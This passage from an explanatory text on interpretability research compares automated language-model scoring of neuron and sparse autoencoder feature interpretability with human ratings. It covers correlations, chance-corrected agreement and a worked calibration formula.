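Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, ranked the features much as the authors did, with a correlation of 0.83. On a subset of 56 features, four larger models correlated with the human scores at 0.76 to 0.83, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached only 0.52. It could barely do the task and was right just 27% of the time. A newer model might do better than any of these.

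The two authors' scores correlated at 0.87 on the 40 features both rated (95% interval about 0.77 to 0.93), but each author saw only three to five questions per feature. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one author's and 0.69 with the other's, so whether Claude is as good as a second human rater depends on which author is the standard.

A language model's scores can correlate highly with people's scores and still give a different fraction of interpretable features. The model could rank every feature exactly as a person does but put far fewer above a cut-off, like the strict rater in the example with 60 neurons. Paulo and Belrose found that people mostly scored features as more interpretable than the language model did. They saw this as a good sign because it suggests that models aren't finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. It also means that a fraction from a language model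 is probably lower than the one people would give.

How well automated scores agree with human raters also depends on the automated task. Many studies have a language model predict activations from a written description, as Korznikov and colleagues did. The model's scores had a correlation with human accuracy at finding the intruder of 0.48 when it judged whole texts, and 0.77 when it judged whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. The descriptions may explain part of the difference, because one that captures the topic but not the exact token will do badly on the token task and passably on the whole-text task.

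Two other studies report very high agreement, but their figures are harder to interpret. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of interpretations for 40 sparse autoencoder features without seeing each other's ratings or the automated scores. One researcher's pass/fail verdicts matched the automated ones on 38 features and the other's on 37, so the two agreed with each other on at least 35.

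These percentages also need to be corrected for chance. If a researcher and the automated score each passed 90% of the features, they would agree on 82% by chance alone. The same researchers also used three labels to classify how each feature's inputs relate to its effects on the output. They agreed on 70% of features, with a kappa of 0.58. This task left more room for disagreement and probably gives a better idea of how closely two experts agree.

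For *C²R* (2026), three people recruited at a university repeated GPT-5-mini's work on 30 features, writing descriptions and then predicting activations. The model matched 97.3% of their predictions, but the correlation between human and model scores was only 0.74, possibly because most predictions were easy. With 15 predictions per feature, one or two different answers can change a feature's rank while hardly affecting the overall agreement rate.

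All three of these studies used sparse autoencoder features. Ordinary neurons are usually more polysemantic, and a language model might accept a label such as "weddings or phone numbers" more or less readily than people do. For image models, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) replaced the participants in the forced-choice test with a measure of image similarity, and reported a high correlation with human results. That supports using the measure to predict how people would do on this test, but the limits on what the test can show also apply to the measure.

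A study could use people to calibrate a language model instead of replacing them. Suppose that a model rates 5,000 neurons and passes 25% of them, and that people also rate a random 300. If the model passes 60% of the neurons that people pass and 5% of those that people fail, its sensitivity is 0.60 and its specificity 0.95, with human verdicts as the standard. The correction then gives

(0.25 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.55 ≈ 36%

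as the fraction that people would have passed. A comparison between two networks would need a separate human sample from each, because a model's error rates may change when the activation function does.
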